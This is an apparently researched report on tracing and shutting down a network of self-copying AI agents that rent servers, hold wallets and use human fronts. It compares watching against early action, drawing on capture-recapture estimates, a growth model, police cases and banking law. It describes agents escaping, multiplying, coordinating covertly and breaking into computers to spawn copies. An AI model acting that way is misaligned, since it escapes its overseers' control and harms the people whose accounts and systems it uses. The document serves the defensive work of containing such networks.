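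They also tested four methods on cases with a known answer. For example, the local authorities' list had 94 people, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists. The researchers hid that total and tried to estimate it from the overlaps among those 40. Across ten such tests, the typical estimate was 16% to 41% too low, depending on the method.

The estimate can also be too high. If one group of members rents servers and a different group receives payments, the lists will barely overlap and the formula will greatly overestimate the network's size. No calculation based on these two lists would count members who could never appear on either, such as the twelve helpers in the earlier example who ran on their employers' accounts.

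### If the network changes between the searches

The simple formula also assumes a closed population, which no wallets join or leave. Growth alone distorts the estimate little. Suppose the payments team finds 40 of 100 wallets, the network grows to 150, and the rental team then finds 30% of the 150, or 45. About 12 wallets should be on both lists, so the formula gives 40 × 45 / 12 = 150, the current size.

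Replacement is a bigger problem. Suppose the network stays at 100, but half the members abandon their wallets for new ones between the searches. Only 20 of the first team's 40 wallets are still in use. The second team finds 30 wallets, of which about 6 are on the first list, and the formula gives 200.

Agents can replace wallets at almost no cost, so the two searches should cover the same few days where possible. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes models for changing populations, most of which assume that members join or leave only between searches. These models need more than two searches, and each search takes time.

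### Estimates for criminals and for AI agents

Criminologists have used these methods on offenders for decades. *Estimating the Size of Criminal Populations* (Rossmo and Routledge, 1990) applied them to fugitives in Vancouver, and *Fishing for phishes* (2007) used the overlap between two lists of reported sites to estimate the extent of phishing. Macdonald (2016) studied buyers, vendors and money launderers on three websites that trade in stolen financial data. Few people appeared on more than one site, and Macdonald concluded that the sites were probably parts of one much larger market.

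A single list can be enough to estimate how many people were missed, if it records repeat catches. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, counted how often Dutch police in five regions caught the same person with an illegal firearm. In 1998 and 1999, police caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and 5 three times. So few repeats suggest that the chance of being caught was low. For people with a 25% chance of being caught at least once, each one on the list stands for three others who were not caught. Adding up the uncaught people gave an estimate of about 60,000, more than 20 times the 2,638 on record.

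Van der Heijden and colleagues warn that their method fails if the first catch changes the chance of a second, for instance because the police then keep the person under surveillance. The same problem arises when investigators find a wallet and start watching it, because they will see it repeatedly. If they count those sightings as new catches, members will seem easier to find than they are, and the estimate will be too low.

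*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) also gives an estimate for AI agents, based on the archive of the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left each other messages. The archive contains 3,103 user names, but agents often used several. However, the test environment had given each run a made-up calendar date, and many agents put it in their names. Lütje found 332 different dates. If the dates were random, some runs would share one by chance, and it would take about 876 runs to produce that many (95% interval 774 to 995). Other methods give roughly 800 to 1,400 runs.

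Counting names would therefore have overstated the number of runs more than threefold. The figure of 876 could be too low if some dates were more likely than others. Investigators of a flagged agent probably won't find such a convenient mark.

The tracing teams can still make a rough check of their own. The National Academies describe border studies that measure how often guards catch recruits who try to cross undetected. A separate team could similarly run 20 test wallets that pay for and rent servers as copies might. If the tracing teams found 8 of them without being told which wallets were tests, that would suggest they find about 40% of such wallets, and that their 58 known members belong to a network of about 145. The test wallets would have to be as quiet as the real members, which is hard to arrange without knowing how quiet those are.

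### A simple model of growth and discovery

A more complete map is worth waiting for only if investigators find members faster than the network adds them. The following model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for a real network of AI agents.

Call the size of the network at the start 1, and suppose investigators know none of its members. The network grows at a rate *g*, so after *t* days its size is e^(*gt*). Investigators find each unknown member at a rate λ. Known members keep making copies while investigators watch them, and each new copy starts out unknown. If *U* is the size of the unknown part, then:

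daily change in *U* = *g*·e^(*gt*) − λ·*U*

The first term is new members and the second is members found. Starting from *U* = 1, the solution is:

*U*(*t*) = [*g*·e^(*gt*) + λ·e^(−λ*t*)] / (*g* + λ)

At the start, *U* changes by *g* − λ per day, so watching helps only if λ is greater than *g*. Otherwise the unknown part grows from the first day. If watching does help, *U* falls until *g*²·e^(*gt*) equals λ²·e^(−λ*t*), and then rises. Solving for *t* gives the best time to act:

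*t* = 2·ln(λ/*g*) / (*g* + λ)

Suppose *g* is 0.05 a day, so the network doubles every two weeks, and λ is 0.3 a day. The best time to act is then 2 × 1.792 / 0.35, or about 10.2 days. By that time, a network that began with 100 members has 167. Investigators know 139 of them and have missed 28, which is 28% of the network's starting size.

At that point the network is adding members as fast as investigators find them, about eight a day. If investigators wait longer, their list of known members will improve, but more members will be unknown.

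Growth can be much faster than this. The number of agents on the Hugging Face message board rose from 53 to 76 in three hours. At that pace, investigators would have to find each unknown member within about eight hours on average to keep up.

### The risk of an alert

Now add a risk that the network notices. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that something alerts it, after which all the members move and the map becomes worthless. Investigators don't notice the alert and act on the day they had planned. If *a* is the daily rate of alerts, the expected number of members out of reach is:

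e^(−*at*)·*U*(*t*) + (1 − e^(−*at*))·e^(*gt*)

The first part covers the case with no alert, in which only the unknown members escape, and the second covers the case with an alert, in which everyone escapes. When *a* and *g* are both 0.05, the best time is ln(λ/*g*) / (λ + 2*g*) = 1.792 / 0.4, or about 4.5 days.

| Days watched | Members missed, with no risk of an alert | Expected members out of reach, with the 5% risk |
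|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 63 | 67 |
| 4.5 | 40 | 57 |
| 7 | 31 | 64 |
| 10 | 28 | 82 |
| 15 | 31 | 126 |
| 20 | 39 | 186 |

The numbers can exceed 100 because the network keeps growing. When there is a risk of an alert, waiting more than about 12 days is worse than acting on the first day, when investigators haven't identified anyone.

The assumption that an alert destroys the whole map is pessimistic, since old payments stay on the public ledger. If investigators lost only half of the known members after an alert, the best time to stop watching would be at about 6 days, with 47 members out of reach.

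The speed of discovery matters more. If λ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best time to stop watching under the original 5% risk is about 3.5 days, with 92 members still out of reach, so investigators this slow gain very little by watching.

### What one more day is worth

Another day of watching is worthwhile if it is likely to reveal more members than the network will add that day plus the known members investigators can expect to lose to an alert.

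In the example with the 5% risk, investigators on day 2 can expect to find about 17 members a day. The network adds 5 to 6 a day, and the risk of an alert lowers the expected gain by about 2, so another day of watching gains about 9. By day 8 they find only about 6 a day, while the network adds more than 7 and the risk lowers the gain by 4, so another day is a net loss. These averages allow for the chance that an alert has already happened.

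Investigators who already know part of the network have less to gain from more watching. In the earlier case, they know 58 wallets and an estimated 42 are missing. With the same rates of growth and discovery and no risk of an alert, they should watch for another 7 days, which would reduce the number missing to about 24. With the 5% risk, they should watch for only 1.7 days, which would reduce the expected number out of reach from 42 to 38. Four wallets may be too few to justify watching any longer at all.

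If the true total is 180 wallets, then 122 are missing and the best time to act is 3.3 days. Acting then reduces the expected number out of reach to 88. Investigators who underestimate the total can therefore act too soon.

The missing members in that example are nearly all quiet ones, which are harder to find, so λ would be lower than it was for the first 58. If it is below about 0.1 a day, watching makes things worse from the first day, which is a reason to act at once. A large number of missing members is therefore a poor reason to keep watching unless investigators are still finding them quickly.

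Investigators can estimate both rates roughly as they work. If the 58 known wallets produce about three new ones a day, *g* is about 0.05. If investigators find 6 wallets in a day and think 42 are missing, λ is about 0.14. But λ depends on the capture-recapture estimate of how many wallets are missing. If 122 are missing, finding the same 6 wallets gives a λ of only about 0.05.

### Harm, regrowth and key members

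The model leaves out the harm that the network does while investigators watch. In the example that starts with 100 members, the network does about 500 member-days of activity in the first 4.5 days and about 1,340 in the first 10.2. If there is no risk of alerting the network, watching for the extra 5.7 days reduces the number of members missed from 40 to 28. Investigators therefore allow about 67 more member-days of activity for each additional member they catch. That may be acceptable if the members only run up small server bills, but hardly if they are emptying people's bank accounts.

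It also counts only up to the day investigators act, and the survivors can grow back after that. At the same rate of growth, 28 survivors would grow back to 100 in about 26 days, and 57 would take about 11 days.

However, small groups may not recover. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of agents that work together to break into computers and run more agents there. Larger groups succeed more often, while each agent has the same chance of being lost whatever the group's size. As a result, groups below a critical size shrink and groups above it grow. In one illustration, a group of 16 would die out, but a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

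If a flagged network behaved this way and its critical size were 50, it would die out with 28 survivors but not with 57. Watching could also give a network time to grow past its critical size, so *g* would rise during the wait. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not show whether any current population is near such a threshold. An agent that buys its servers may not need help from the others to grow.

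Finally, the model treats all members alike, although one that holds the money or assigns the work may matter more than dozens of others. In the attack on Hugging Face, activity fell sharply after all the central coordinators' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues note that many other runs had also ended by then and that the attack had produced little of use to the agents, so the loss of the coordinators may explain only part of the fall.

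In the network of 180, investigators know 58 members, including 25 of the 30 active ones. If only active members start new copies, acting now would leave five members able to do so. Investigators would then gain more from looking for those five than from finding another fifty quiet members.

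## What long observation achieved and cost in criminal investigations

Police have often delayed arrests to map networks of people, though nobody has yet watched a network of AI agents for months to map it. Four of these police investigations are well documented. In Montreal, police seized drugs for two years without arresting anyone. Dutch police secretly ran a drug market, the FBI secretly ran a phone service for criminals, and US firearms agents let suspects keep buying guns.

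### Seizing drugs without making arrests

Project Caviar targeted hashish and cocaine importers in Montreal between 1994 and 1996. The Montreal Police and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police worked on it with agencies from six other countries. Under their mandate, they were to seize any shipment they identified but arrest nobody until the investigation ended. They seized 11 shipments over two years and recorded the traffickers' phone calls throughout.

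The documentation of the public *Caviar* dataset divides the investigation into 11 phases. Fifteen participants appear in the first phase and 41 in the last, and no phase has more than 42. Investigators identified 110 participants over the two years. Arrests after the first phase could therefore have reached only 15 of them, although some of the other 95 had probably not joined yet. Extra wiretaps may also account for part of the growth in the number of participants.

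The calls produced 318 names, and 208 of those people had nothing to do with the trafficking. Most had only come up in conversation. Twenty-two participants eventually went on trial. Six of them had legitimate occupations and no direct role in planning or moving the drugs. One of the six, a financial investor, received one of the harsher sentences. If police had arrested couriers early, they might never have found this investor.

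The repeated seizures also changed how the network worked. In *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, Morselli and Petit (2007) reconstructed it from the intercepted calls and found that it became less centralised and that different people were critical at different times. They suggest that this flexibility, which researchers usually treat as a strength, may have made the final collapse worse under such close surveillance, presumably because members who reorganise have to contact new people while the police are listening.

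By waiting, the police let through any shipment they failed to identify, and nobody can count unidentified shipments. The agencies chose when to end the investigation, and they ended it with arrests.

### Running the service that suspects used

Dutch police began investigating Hansa, a drug market on the dark web (sites reached through anonymising software), in the autumn of 2016. According to WIRED, Hansa had 3,600 dealers and more than 24,000 drug listings at its height. Europol's press release, reprinted in *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017), explains that the police took over the market on 20 June 2017 with authorisation from the Dutch judicial authorities. They ran it for about four weeks before shutting it down on 20 July.

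American authorities closed AlphaBay, a larger market, in early July. According to *Dark Web Solutions*, a factsheet from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the agencies planned the two operations in sequence because they expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa. So many did that the police struggled to keep up. A Dutch official told Krebs on Security (2017) that officers wanted to check incoming orders for large amounts going to one place, and that they closed registration to new users for a few days.

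If the police had shut Hansa on the day they took control, they would have missed all these new arrivals. The police passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol. The information was still useful seven months later, when the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2018) announced that officers were visiting suspected buyers.

Meanwhile, the police were running a working drug market. They intercepted hundreds of deliveries, according to DutchNews.nl's *Police takeover of ‘dark web’ marketplace sends shock waves through underworld* (2017). That is few compared with 10,000 foreign addresses, so most of the drugs probably reached their buyers. Dealers also found somewhere else to sell. Membership of Dream Market, another dark-web market, grew by a third to around 17,500 accounts, though the closure of AlphaBay must explain some of that growth.

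Corder, Perry and Spagat of the Associated Press report that when the FBI closed a Canadian encrypted phone company in 2018, the company's users moved to other networks. The FBI responded by creating its own secure messaging service, ANOM, which launched in October 2019 and ran for about 20 months in an operation called Trojan Shield.

Every ANOM phone copied each message to a server in a third country, which regularly passed the data to the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI’s Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* reports that criminals sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups and the FBI collected more than 27 million messages. The investigation led to 800 arrests, seizures of more than 8 tons of cocaine and 250 firearms, and dozens of public corruption cases. Most of this would have been impossible in the first months, because ANOM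 became much more popular after police shut down two rivals, EncroChat in July 2020 and Sky Global in March 2021.

Investigators also used ANOM to prevent some crimes while the phones were still running, acting on more than 150 threats to people's lives. The Justice Department doesn't estimate how many crimes went ahead anyway.

404 Media's *Cocaine in Private Jets and Sex Toys* describes leaked documents that the FBI used to persuade a judge to let the collection of messages continue. The authorities ended the operation in June 2021 with two days of raids, in which 9,000 officers searched more than 700 places. US prosecutors had charged 17 distributors of the phones, and all eight of those extradited so far have admitted taking part in the conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*.

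### Letting guns go

Operation Fast and Furious began on 31 October 2009, when a gun shop told the Phoenix office of the ATF, the US firearms agency, that four people had bought several AK-47-style rifles. Agents soon concluded that the four were straw purchasers, people who buy guns for someone else, and that the guns were going to violent Mexican drug traffickers. The ATF and the local US Attorney's Office decided to leave the buyers alone while building a case against the leaders.

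*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Horowitz, 2012) gives the best account. Horowitz told Congress that the suspects bought over 2,000 guns for about $1.5 million, and that agents seized about 100 of them, roughly 5%.

One of the buyers, Jaime Avila, had been a suspect since November 2009. He bought three rifles on 16 January 2010. The ATF found out three days later but did not look for him or the rifles. Brian Terry, a US border agent, was shot dead on 14 December, and investigators found two of the three rifles at the scene. The ATF arrested Avila the next day, its first arrest in the case. Prosecutors indicted 20 people in January 2011, almost 15 months after the investigation began.

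Agents identified more than 40 suspects in that time, but they probably did not need so long. Horowitz found that they had enough evidence to act against individual buyers much earlier. In December 2009, the DEA also gave the ATF information that might have identified an important figure in the network. The ATF missed a chance to follow it up because it had too few agents available before the holidays. The FBI and DEA turned out to be investigating the same person already.

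Several people could have ended the operation, including supervisors in Phoenix, the prosecutors and the ATF's leadership in Washington. Horowitz found no persuasive evidence that any supervisor in Phoenix had raised serious concerns about public safety. The ATF's deputy director asked for an "exit strategy", but neither he nor the acting director reviewed it until after the indictments became public, and nobody carried it out.

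### What removing members does to a network

Waiting for a good map of a criminal network is worthwhile only if acting on it breaks up the network, and the research on this is discouraging. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated attacks on criminal networks using Dutch police intelligence. They found that removing carefully chosen members could make a network stronger, and they recommend intervening early, before it has organised itself to be as resilient as possible. But they also expect success to take a long time. According to a summary in Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), disruption may make a network more efficient at first but gradually makes it more visible, which helps police find the people who replace its central members.

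van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, also used Dutch police intelligence and came close to the opposite conclusion about visibility. In their model, each person weighs the benefits of working with others against the risks. Arrests can leave a network with fewer connections, which makes it harder to track, and with more criminal activity than before. Arresting the people who link different parts of the network was among the most effective strategies, but the effect wore off.

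Both results come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about how the remaining members rebuild. In *Come at the king, you best not miss*, Berlusconi (2021) studied a real case that resembles an experiment. In June 2009, Italian police arrested a central member of a drug network, whom Berlusconi calls N3, because of a misunderstanding between the teams running two investigations. One team, working on Operation Cicala, kept listening to the other members for another year.

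| | Before the arrest (217 days) | First 197 days after | Next 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members observed | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Working ties between members | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Drug shipments organised | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The network shrank its operations sharply and then partly recovered. Members also became more careful, with senior figures less involved in daily business for a while and more messages later going through intermediaries. This fits van Elteren and colleagues' account of visibility better than Duijn and colleagues'. However, police were also seizing shipments, which may explain some of the change.

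Only 27 of the 63 people observed before the arrest appeared in the next phase, and 41 of the 68 people in that phase were new. A map of the network from early 2009 would have been mostly out of date within months. The new people may have been involved all along without the police noticing, but then the first map would also have been a poor guide. Investigators still followed enough of the network to arrest most of its members in July 2010.

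Other studies suggest that partial arrests often achieve little. Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web*, examined Brazilian police raids on an online child abuse forum. They calculate that police would have had to remove about 60% of the forum's core users to break the network apart, and that the actual arrests did about as much damage as removing people at random. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on a darknet drug market with 7,295 users. Removing the most important members worked in large-scale attacks. When an attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals was more effective.

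Suppose a similar 60% threshold applied to a network of agents. Investigators who knew of 58 wallets would be close to the threshold if the network had 100, but only about halfway to it if the network had 180.

How quickly police strike also matters. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a Brazilian police intelligence network, points out that a network takes time to settle into a new form after an attack. If police can strike again before then, they can treat the network as though it doesn't adapt.

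Secretive groups may be especially hard to weaken through arrests. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, by Manzi and Calderoni, modelled drug trafficking groups over five years, using details from an investigation in Naples. In the model, groups that put efficiency first did better when there were few arrests, but those that put secrecy first were more likely to survive heavy waves of arrests, partly because their low profile delayed police action.

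### Control, recovery and growth

The four investigations differed most in how much the police controlled while they waited.

| Investigation | Control of the channel | Recovery of what got through | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviar | Police heard calls but did not control shipments | 11 shipments seized | From 15 visible participants to 41 in two years |
| Hansa | Police ran the market but not the deliveries | Hundreds of deliveries intercepted | A rush of new users, which police could pause |
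| ANOM | The FBI received every message and could close the service | Police could act on individual messages | Rapid, especially after rivals closed |
| Fast and Furious | None once a buyer left the shop | About 100 of over 2,000 guns | Purchases continued for many months |

Fast and Furious had the least control, yet its plan depended on seeing where the guns went. Witnesses told Horowitz's office that letting guns "walk" is very different from a controlled delivery, in which officers keep illegal goods under surveillance and step in when they change hands. In Horowitz's view, the poor surveillance should have made supervisors question whether they could responsibly run such a large case.

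The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fast and Furious, the only one of the four with a detailed official account of what went wrong. Horowitz's office reviewed over 100,000 documents and interviewed more than 130 witnesses for that account. Most of the figures for Hansa and ANOM come from the agencies that ran them, which had good reason to count arrests and seizures but little reason to count the drugs that reached buyers.

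### What carries over to software that can copy itself

The lesson about control applies well to AI agents. A developer that runs the flagged agent's model on its own computers can block a single action, much as the FBI could act on a single threat. A stablecoin payment is like a controlled delivery if the issuer is ready to freeze the coins. Once the agent has swapped its stablecoins for ether, investigators are in roughly the ATF's position, except that they can still see where the money went.

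The missed DEA lead is also a reason for investigators to check whether the developer, a cloud provider or another agency already knows who payee A is before they watch the agent for another month to find out.

The Hansa plan might also work on agents. If investigators closed a hosting company that a network relied on, some of its members might move to one that was cooperating with the investigation. But agents would have more places to go than the dealers, who had few options because they needed a market with plenty of buyers, while an agent only needs a server.

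Criminal networks and groups of AI agents differ in how easily they can replace members. N3 had a transport company, suppliers in Spain and relatives he trusted, and the others took months to work around his arrest. A new copy of an agent needs no training and doesn't have to earn anyone's trust.

An agent network still depends on some things that are hard to replace, including its money, its customers and the accounts people have opened for it in their own names. Investigators who want to remove the equivalent of N3 should probably look for a wallet or a front rather than the cleverest copy.

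Networks of agents can also grow much faster than any of these human networks. The number of participants visible in Project Caviar doubled about every 16 months. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack would have doubled in about six hours at the pace of its early growth. A two-year investigation would be too slow for a network growing at anything close to that speed, and arresting members one at a time wouldn't work because the network would recover between arrests.

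A gun that the ATF failed to seize could still kill someone years later, but an escaped copy of an AI agent can be worse because it can multiply.

### Patience and early action

The argument for patience is strongest when investigators want to find people. Project Caviar uncovered investors as well as smugglers, and ANOM led to corruption cases that nobody could have built from one seized phone. Information about people also stays useful for longer. A Hansa buyer's home address was still useful after seven months, but an agent might abandon a rented server within an hour.

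Patience is also less risky if the agent's developer can shut it down within seconds of seeing serious harm.

When a target can copy itself, the case for acting early is stronger than the case for watching longer. The ATF had enough evidence to act in the first months, and at the average rate of purchase, the suspects would have bought over a thousand more guns in the extra year. Duijn and colleagues advise intervening before a network has organised itself, and this probably applies even more to agents because they can organise in hours.

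Operation Cicala suggests that investigators don't always have to choose between stopping a suspect and continuing to watch the network. After police arrested N3, shipments fell from ten to one, but the wiretaps still provided enough evidence to arrest most of the others a year later. This gives some support to the compromise of stopping the flagged agent and any known copies while continuing to watch the people around it.

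This approach would work less well if the human accomplices were starting the copies. Someone who only lent the agent a name can't do much once the agent has stopped, but someone with its program and wallet keys could restart it the same evening.

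## Who may lawfully watch and wait

Anyone may read a public blockchain for as long as they like. For almost everything else, investigators need a company's help, and the law limits what each company can hand over, how long it can leave a suspicious account alone and what it can tell the account holder. The table describes the usual rules in the United States.

| Body | What it can see | What it can do alone | Main legal limit |
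|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Names, transfers, logins | Delay or refuse payments, close the account or leave it open | Must report suspicious activity and keep the report secret |
| Crypto exchange | Customers' names, deposits and withdrawals | The same | The same |
| Stablecoin issuer | The public ledger, and the names of its direct customers | Freeze tokens | Its own terms, court orders and sanctions |
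| Cloud provider | Account details, machines, network traffic | Cap or suspend the account | Generally can't volunteer customer records to the government, except in an emergency or to protect itself |
| AI developer | Prompts and actions, if it runs the model | Block single actions or shut the agent down | Privacy promises to customers, incident-reporting duties |
| Police and prosecutors | Whatever the others send or a court orders | Ask companies to wait | Need legal process for most private records |

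A US law known as section 314(b) lets financial institutions, including banks and exchanges, share suspicions with each other. The Treasury's FinCEN bureau urged them in June 2026 to use it more, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026). Cloud providers and AI developers are not financial institutions, so payee B's exchange couldn't use this law to ask the cloud provider for the name on the flagged agent's account.

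British figures show a similar divide. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* count 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025. Crypto exchanges sent 14,153 of them, while IT and software firms sent 46. Exchanges have a duty to report and most software firms don't, so the low number is a poor measure of how much the software firms noticed.

### Asking a bank to keep an account open

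A bank that suspects a customer will often want to close the account, which would stop investigators from watching it. In the United States, police can ask the bank in writing to leave the account open, which is known as a keep-open request.

FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) explains how banks and money services businesses, which include crypto exchanges, should handle a request from law enforcement to keep an account open. The institution may refuse. If it already knows from a subpoena or similar demand that an account is under investigation, FinCEN recommends that it notify law enforcement before deciding what to do with the account.

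The 2007 guidance gave no legal protection to a bank that cooperated. Congress added some in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and that provision is now section 5333 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code.

| | 2007 guidance | Section 5333 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A supervisor or a prosecutor's office | A federal agency that has first notified FinCEN, or a state, tribal or local agency with FinCEN's agreement |
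| Purpose | The request must state it | Left to guidance that the Treasury must issue |
| Duration | Six months at most, renewable | The request must have an end date, but the section sets no maximum |
| Copy to FinCEN | Not required | Within two business days, with word on whether the bank has complied |
| Protection for the bank | None | No liability or adverse supervisory action, within limits |
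| Suspicious activity reports | Still due | Still due |

The Treasury seems not to have published its guidance. In January 2021, FinCEN (2021) called it "forthcoming" in answers to banks' questions. FinCEN's web page *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020*, which lists documents issued under the Act, still had no entry for it in spring 2026. Agencies can presumably keep following the 2007 format.

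The protection is also narrow. It covers liability "under this subchapter", meaning one part of the bank-reporting laws. Counsel Stack reproduces a similar provision for a separate record-keeping law. The federal money-laundering crimes are in a different title of the code. Neither provision mentions lawsuits by victims whose money the bank let leave an account it knew was suspicious.

Section 5333 does not protect anything the bank did before the date of the request or after the request's end date. If a bank holds an account open for a week because of a phone call while the police draft the letter, it has no protection for that week.

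A keep-open request doesn't pause the bank's reporting. FinCEN (2025) explains that a bank generally has 30 days to report after it detects suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The rule's threshold is $5,000 in total, which payee A's $900 a week would pass in the sixth week. If the activity continues, the bank can follow an optional timetable and file on day 30 and again on day 150, so it would send two reports to FinCEN during a six-month watch and none to the customer.

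None of this applies to the agent's own wallet, because no company holds it and nobody needs permission to leave it open. A stablecoin issuer that agreed to hold off on freezing the agent's tokens, however, might not be protected. The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, requires licensed issuers to be treated as financial institutions for anti-money-laundering purposes. But section 5333 protects a company that maintains a "customer account or customer transaction", and an agent that got its tokens from somebody else is not the issuer's customer.

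Under section 5326 of the U.S. Code (2020), the Treasury can also order financial institutions and other businesses to record and report specified transactions. Recipients may not disclose the order, which lasts at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews it. An order gives investigators information but does not oblige a bank to keep an account open.

### The British consent regime

In the United Kingdom, a bank that moves money it suspects is criminal may be committing a laundering offence itself. To protect itself, it can report its suspicion and ask for consent to carry out a particular transaction. Section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* sets the timetable:

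1. The authorities have seven working days to refuse, starting on the first working day after the request.
2. If the bank hears nothing in that time, the law treats it as having consent.
3. If they refuse, the bank must wait 31 days, counting the day it receives the refusal.
4. After that it may go ahead, unless a court has extended the wait.

A bank that asks on a Monday may have to wait until Wednesday of the following week for an answer. If the answer is no, the money could be stuck until 39 days after the request, even without a court extension. Most decisions are much quicker. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports an average of 2.8 days. It also reports 151 applications to extend the wait, twice as many as the year before.

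Suppose payee B banks in London and tries to forward $5,000 of the $6,000. If the bank asks the authorities for consent and they give it, the payment goes through, the bank has a defence, and investigators can see who receives the money. The American letter covers an account for months, but British consent covers only the acts the bank has asked about, so a long watch could require many requests.

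If the authorities refuse consent, B will notice that the money hasn't moved. They also can't refuse just because waiting is convenient. New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007) summarises a ruling that the agency then in charge needed a good reason to withhold consent and had to grant consent once that reason was gone. Customers may still find it hard to get a quick remedy. *Money laundering*, an article on a later Court of Appeal case, reports that courts should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31 days that follow.

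Crypto exchanges rarely request consent. According to the National Crime Agency, they made 107 of the 57,666 consent requests in 2024–25. Their requests equalled less than 1% of the reports they filed, compared with almost 7% across all sectors.

### What a bank may tell the customer

Many countries forbid banks from "tipping off" a customer, which means warning them about a report or an investigation. The American and British rules differ in what they protect.

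In the United States, a bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) confirms that it may discuss the facts behind the report. The bank can ask a customer where money came from and say that a delay or closure may be related to suspected fraud. It can do both even if a sensible customer would guess that a report exists.

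An American bank could therefore lawfully give payee B a fairly clear warning. Investigators who send a keep-open request should agree with the bank on what its staff will say if B calls about a late payment.

In Britain, section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes it an offence for someone in a regulated business, such as a bank or many law firms, to disclose a report or an investigation if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. A person who did not know or suspect that the disclosure would have this effect has a defence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

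The Court of Appeal first considered this offence in July 2026. The judgment by Males (2026) in *Rex v Osmond* concerns William Osmond, a solicitor convicted by a jury in 2023. Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026) gives the background. The Serious Fraud Office phoned Osmond on 7 June 2018 about a client's £4 million loan towards a house in Mayfair. Osmond called the client the next day, and a week after the Serious Fraud Office's call he travelled to Malta, where the client lived. He also gave investigators a forged engagement letter. He received a suspended sentence of nine months for both offences.

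Osmond argued that the wider investigation was already public, and that he had learned of the loan inquiry from the investigators rather than through his own work. The court rejected both arguments. Part of a public investigation can still be secret, and it doesn't matter who supplied the information if the person received it in a regulated business. Even if a newspaper had reported that the authorities were investigating the flagged agent, telling B that they were also investigating the $6,000 could be an offence.

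Section 333A concerns what a person discloses and the likely effect. A bank employee who explained a delay to a customer's AI assistant could therefore risk breaching it, particularly if the assistant was the flagged agent. No reported case has addressed this. Mishcon de Reya also mention a broader British offence of prejudicing a money-laundering investigation. It can apply outside regulated businesses, so it could cover a cloud provider's staff. In the United States, a court can order a cloud provider not to tell its customer about a demand for records.

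### Controlled delivery and postponed seizure

International law also covers the controlled deliveries that witnesses contrasted with Fast and Furious. The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000) defines controlled delivery as allowing illicit or suspect consignments to cross borders, with the knowledge and under the supervision of the competent authorities, to investigate an offence and identify the people involved. A 1988 UN convention had already provided for controlled delivery of drugs.

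The UN Convention against Corruption (2003) extends the idea to money. It mentions letting goods or funds continue intact, or removing or replacing some or all of them. Police use replacement when they swap most of a drug shipment for harmless powder. Investigators can't replace stablecoins halfway through a transfer, but a cloud provider could quietly replace a large credit with a small one.

The Financial Action Task Force sets the international standards against money laundering. In a note to its Recommendation 30, it asks countries to consider letting investigators postpone or waive an arrest or a seizure of money so they can identify those involved or gather evidence.

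These texts call on states to permit the technique in their own law. They don't authorise any particular operation, and the technique they describe is supervised by a public authority. A developer or exchange that watches an agent's payments without telling anyone is not carrying out a controlled delivery, however careful it is. The agent can rent servers in one country and pay a person in another, so several authorities may have to agree to wait. Any one of them could end the watch by seizing assets in its jurisdiction.

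### When the account's user is an AI

An AI agent is not the customer in any of these systems. If the agent uses a person's login, that person is the customer and may be a victim. If it uses a front, the front is officially the customer.

If an AI agent works through a company, the company's American bank must identify and verify its beneficial owners, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) explains that this means anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company that an AI runs in practice must still name a human manager, so the rule may create a front where there was none.

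The bank's file may be the only official record of who owns the company. Since March 2025, American companies have not had to report their owners to FinCEN. One law firm estimates that this change exempted more than 99.9% of the entities the reporting rule had covered. Since February 2026, a bank can also skip checking who owns an existing corporate customer when that customer opens another account, unless the bank has reason to doubt the ownership information it already has.

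The agent's own wallet has no such check. PolicyRisk's *FinCEN Renews Secret-Sharing Pact with Suspicious Banks* notes that in October 2026 FinCEN withdrew a plan to require extra paperwork for transactions over $3,000 or $10,000 involving wallets like this. Payee B's $6,000 would have exceeded the lower threshold if it went to an exchange.

No US or British law gives a program a right to privacy, but its logs can contain people's private information, including its customers' messages, a front's documents and strangers' files. Investigators who want those records need the same legal authority as in any other case, and sometimes have to notify the person concerned. A court can often delay that notice but not cancel it, which roughly limits how long the watching can stay secret.

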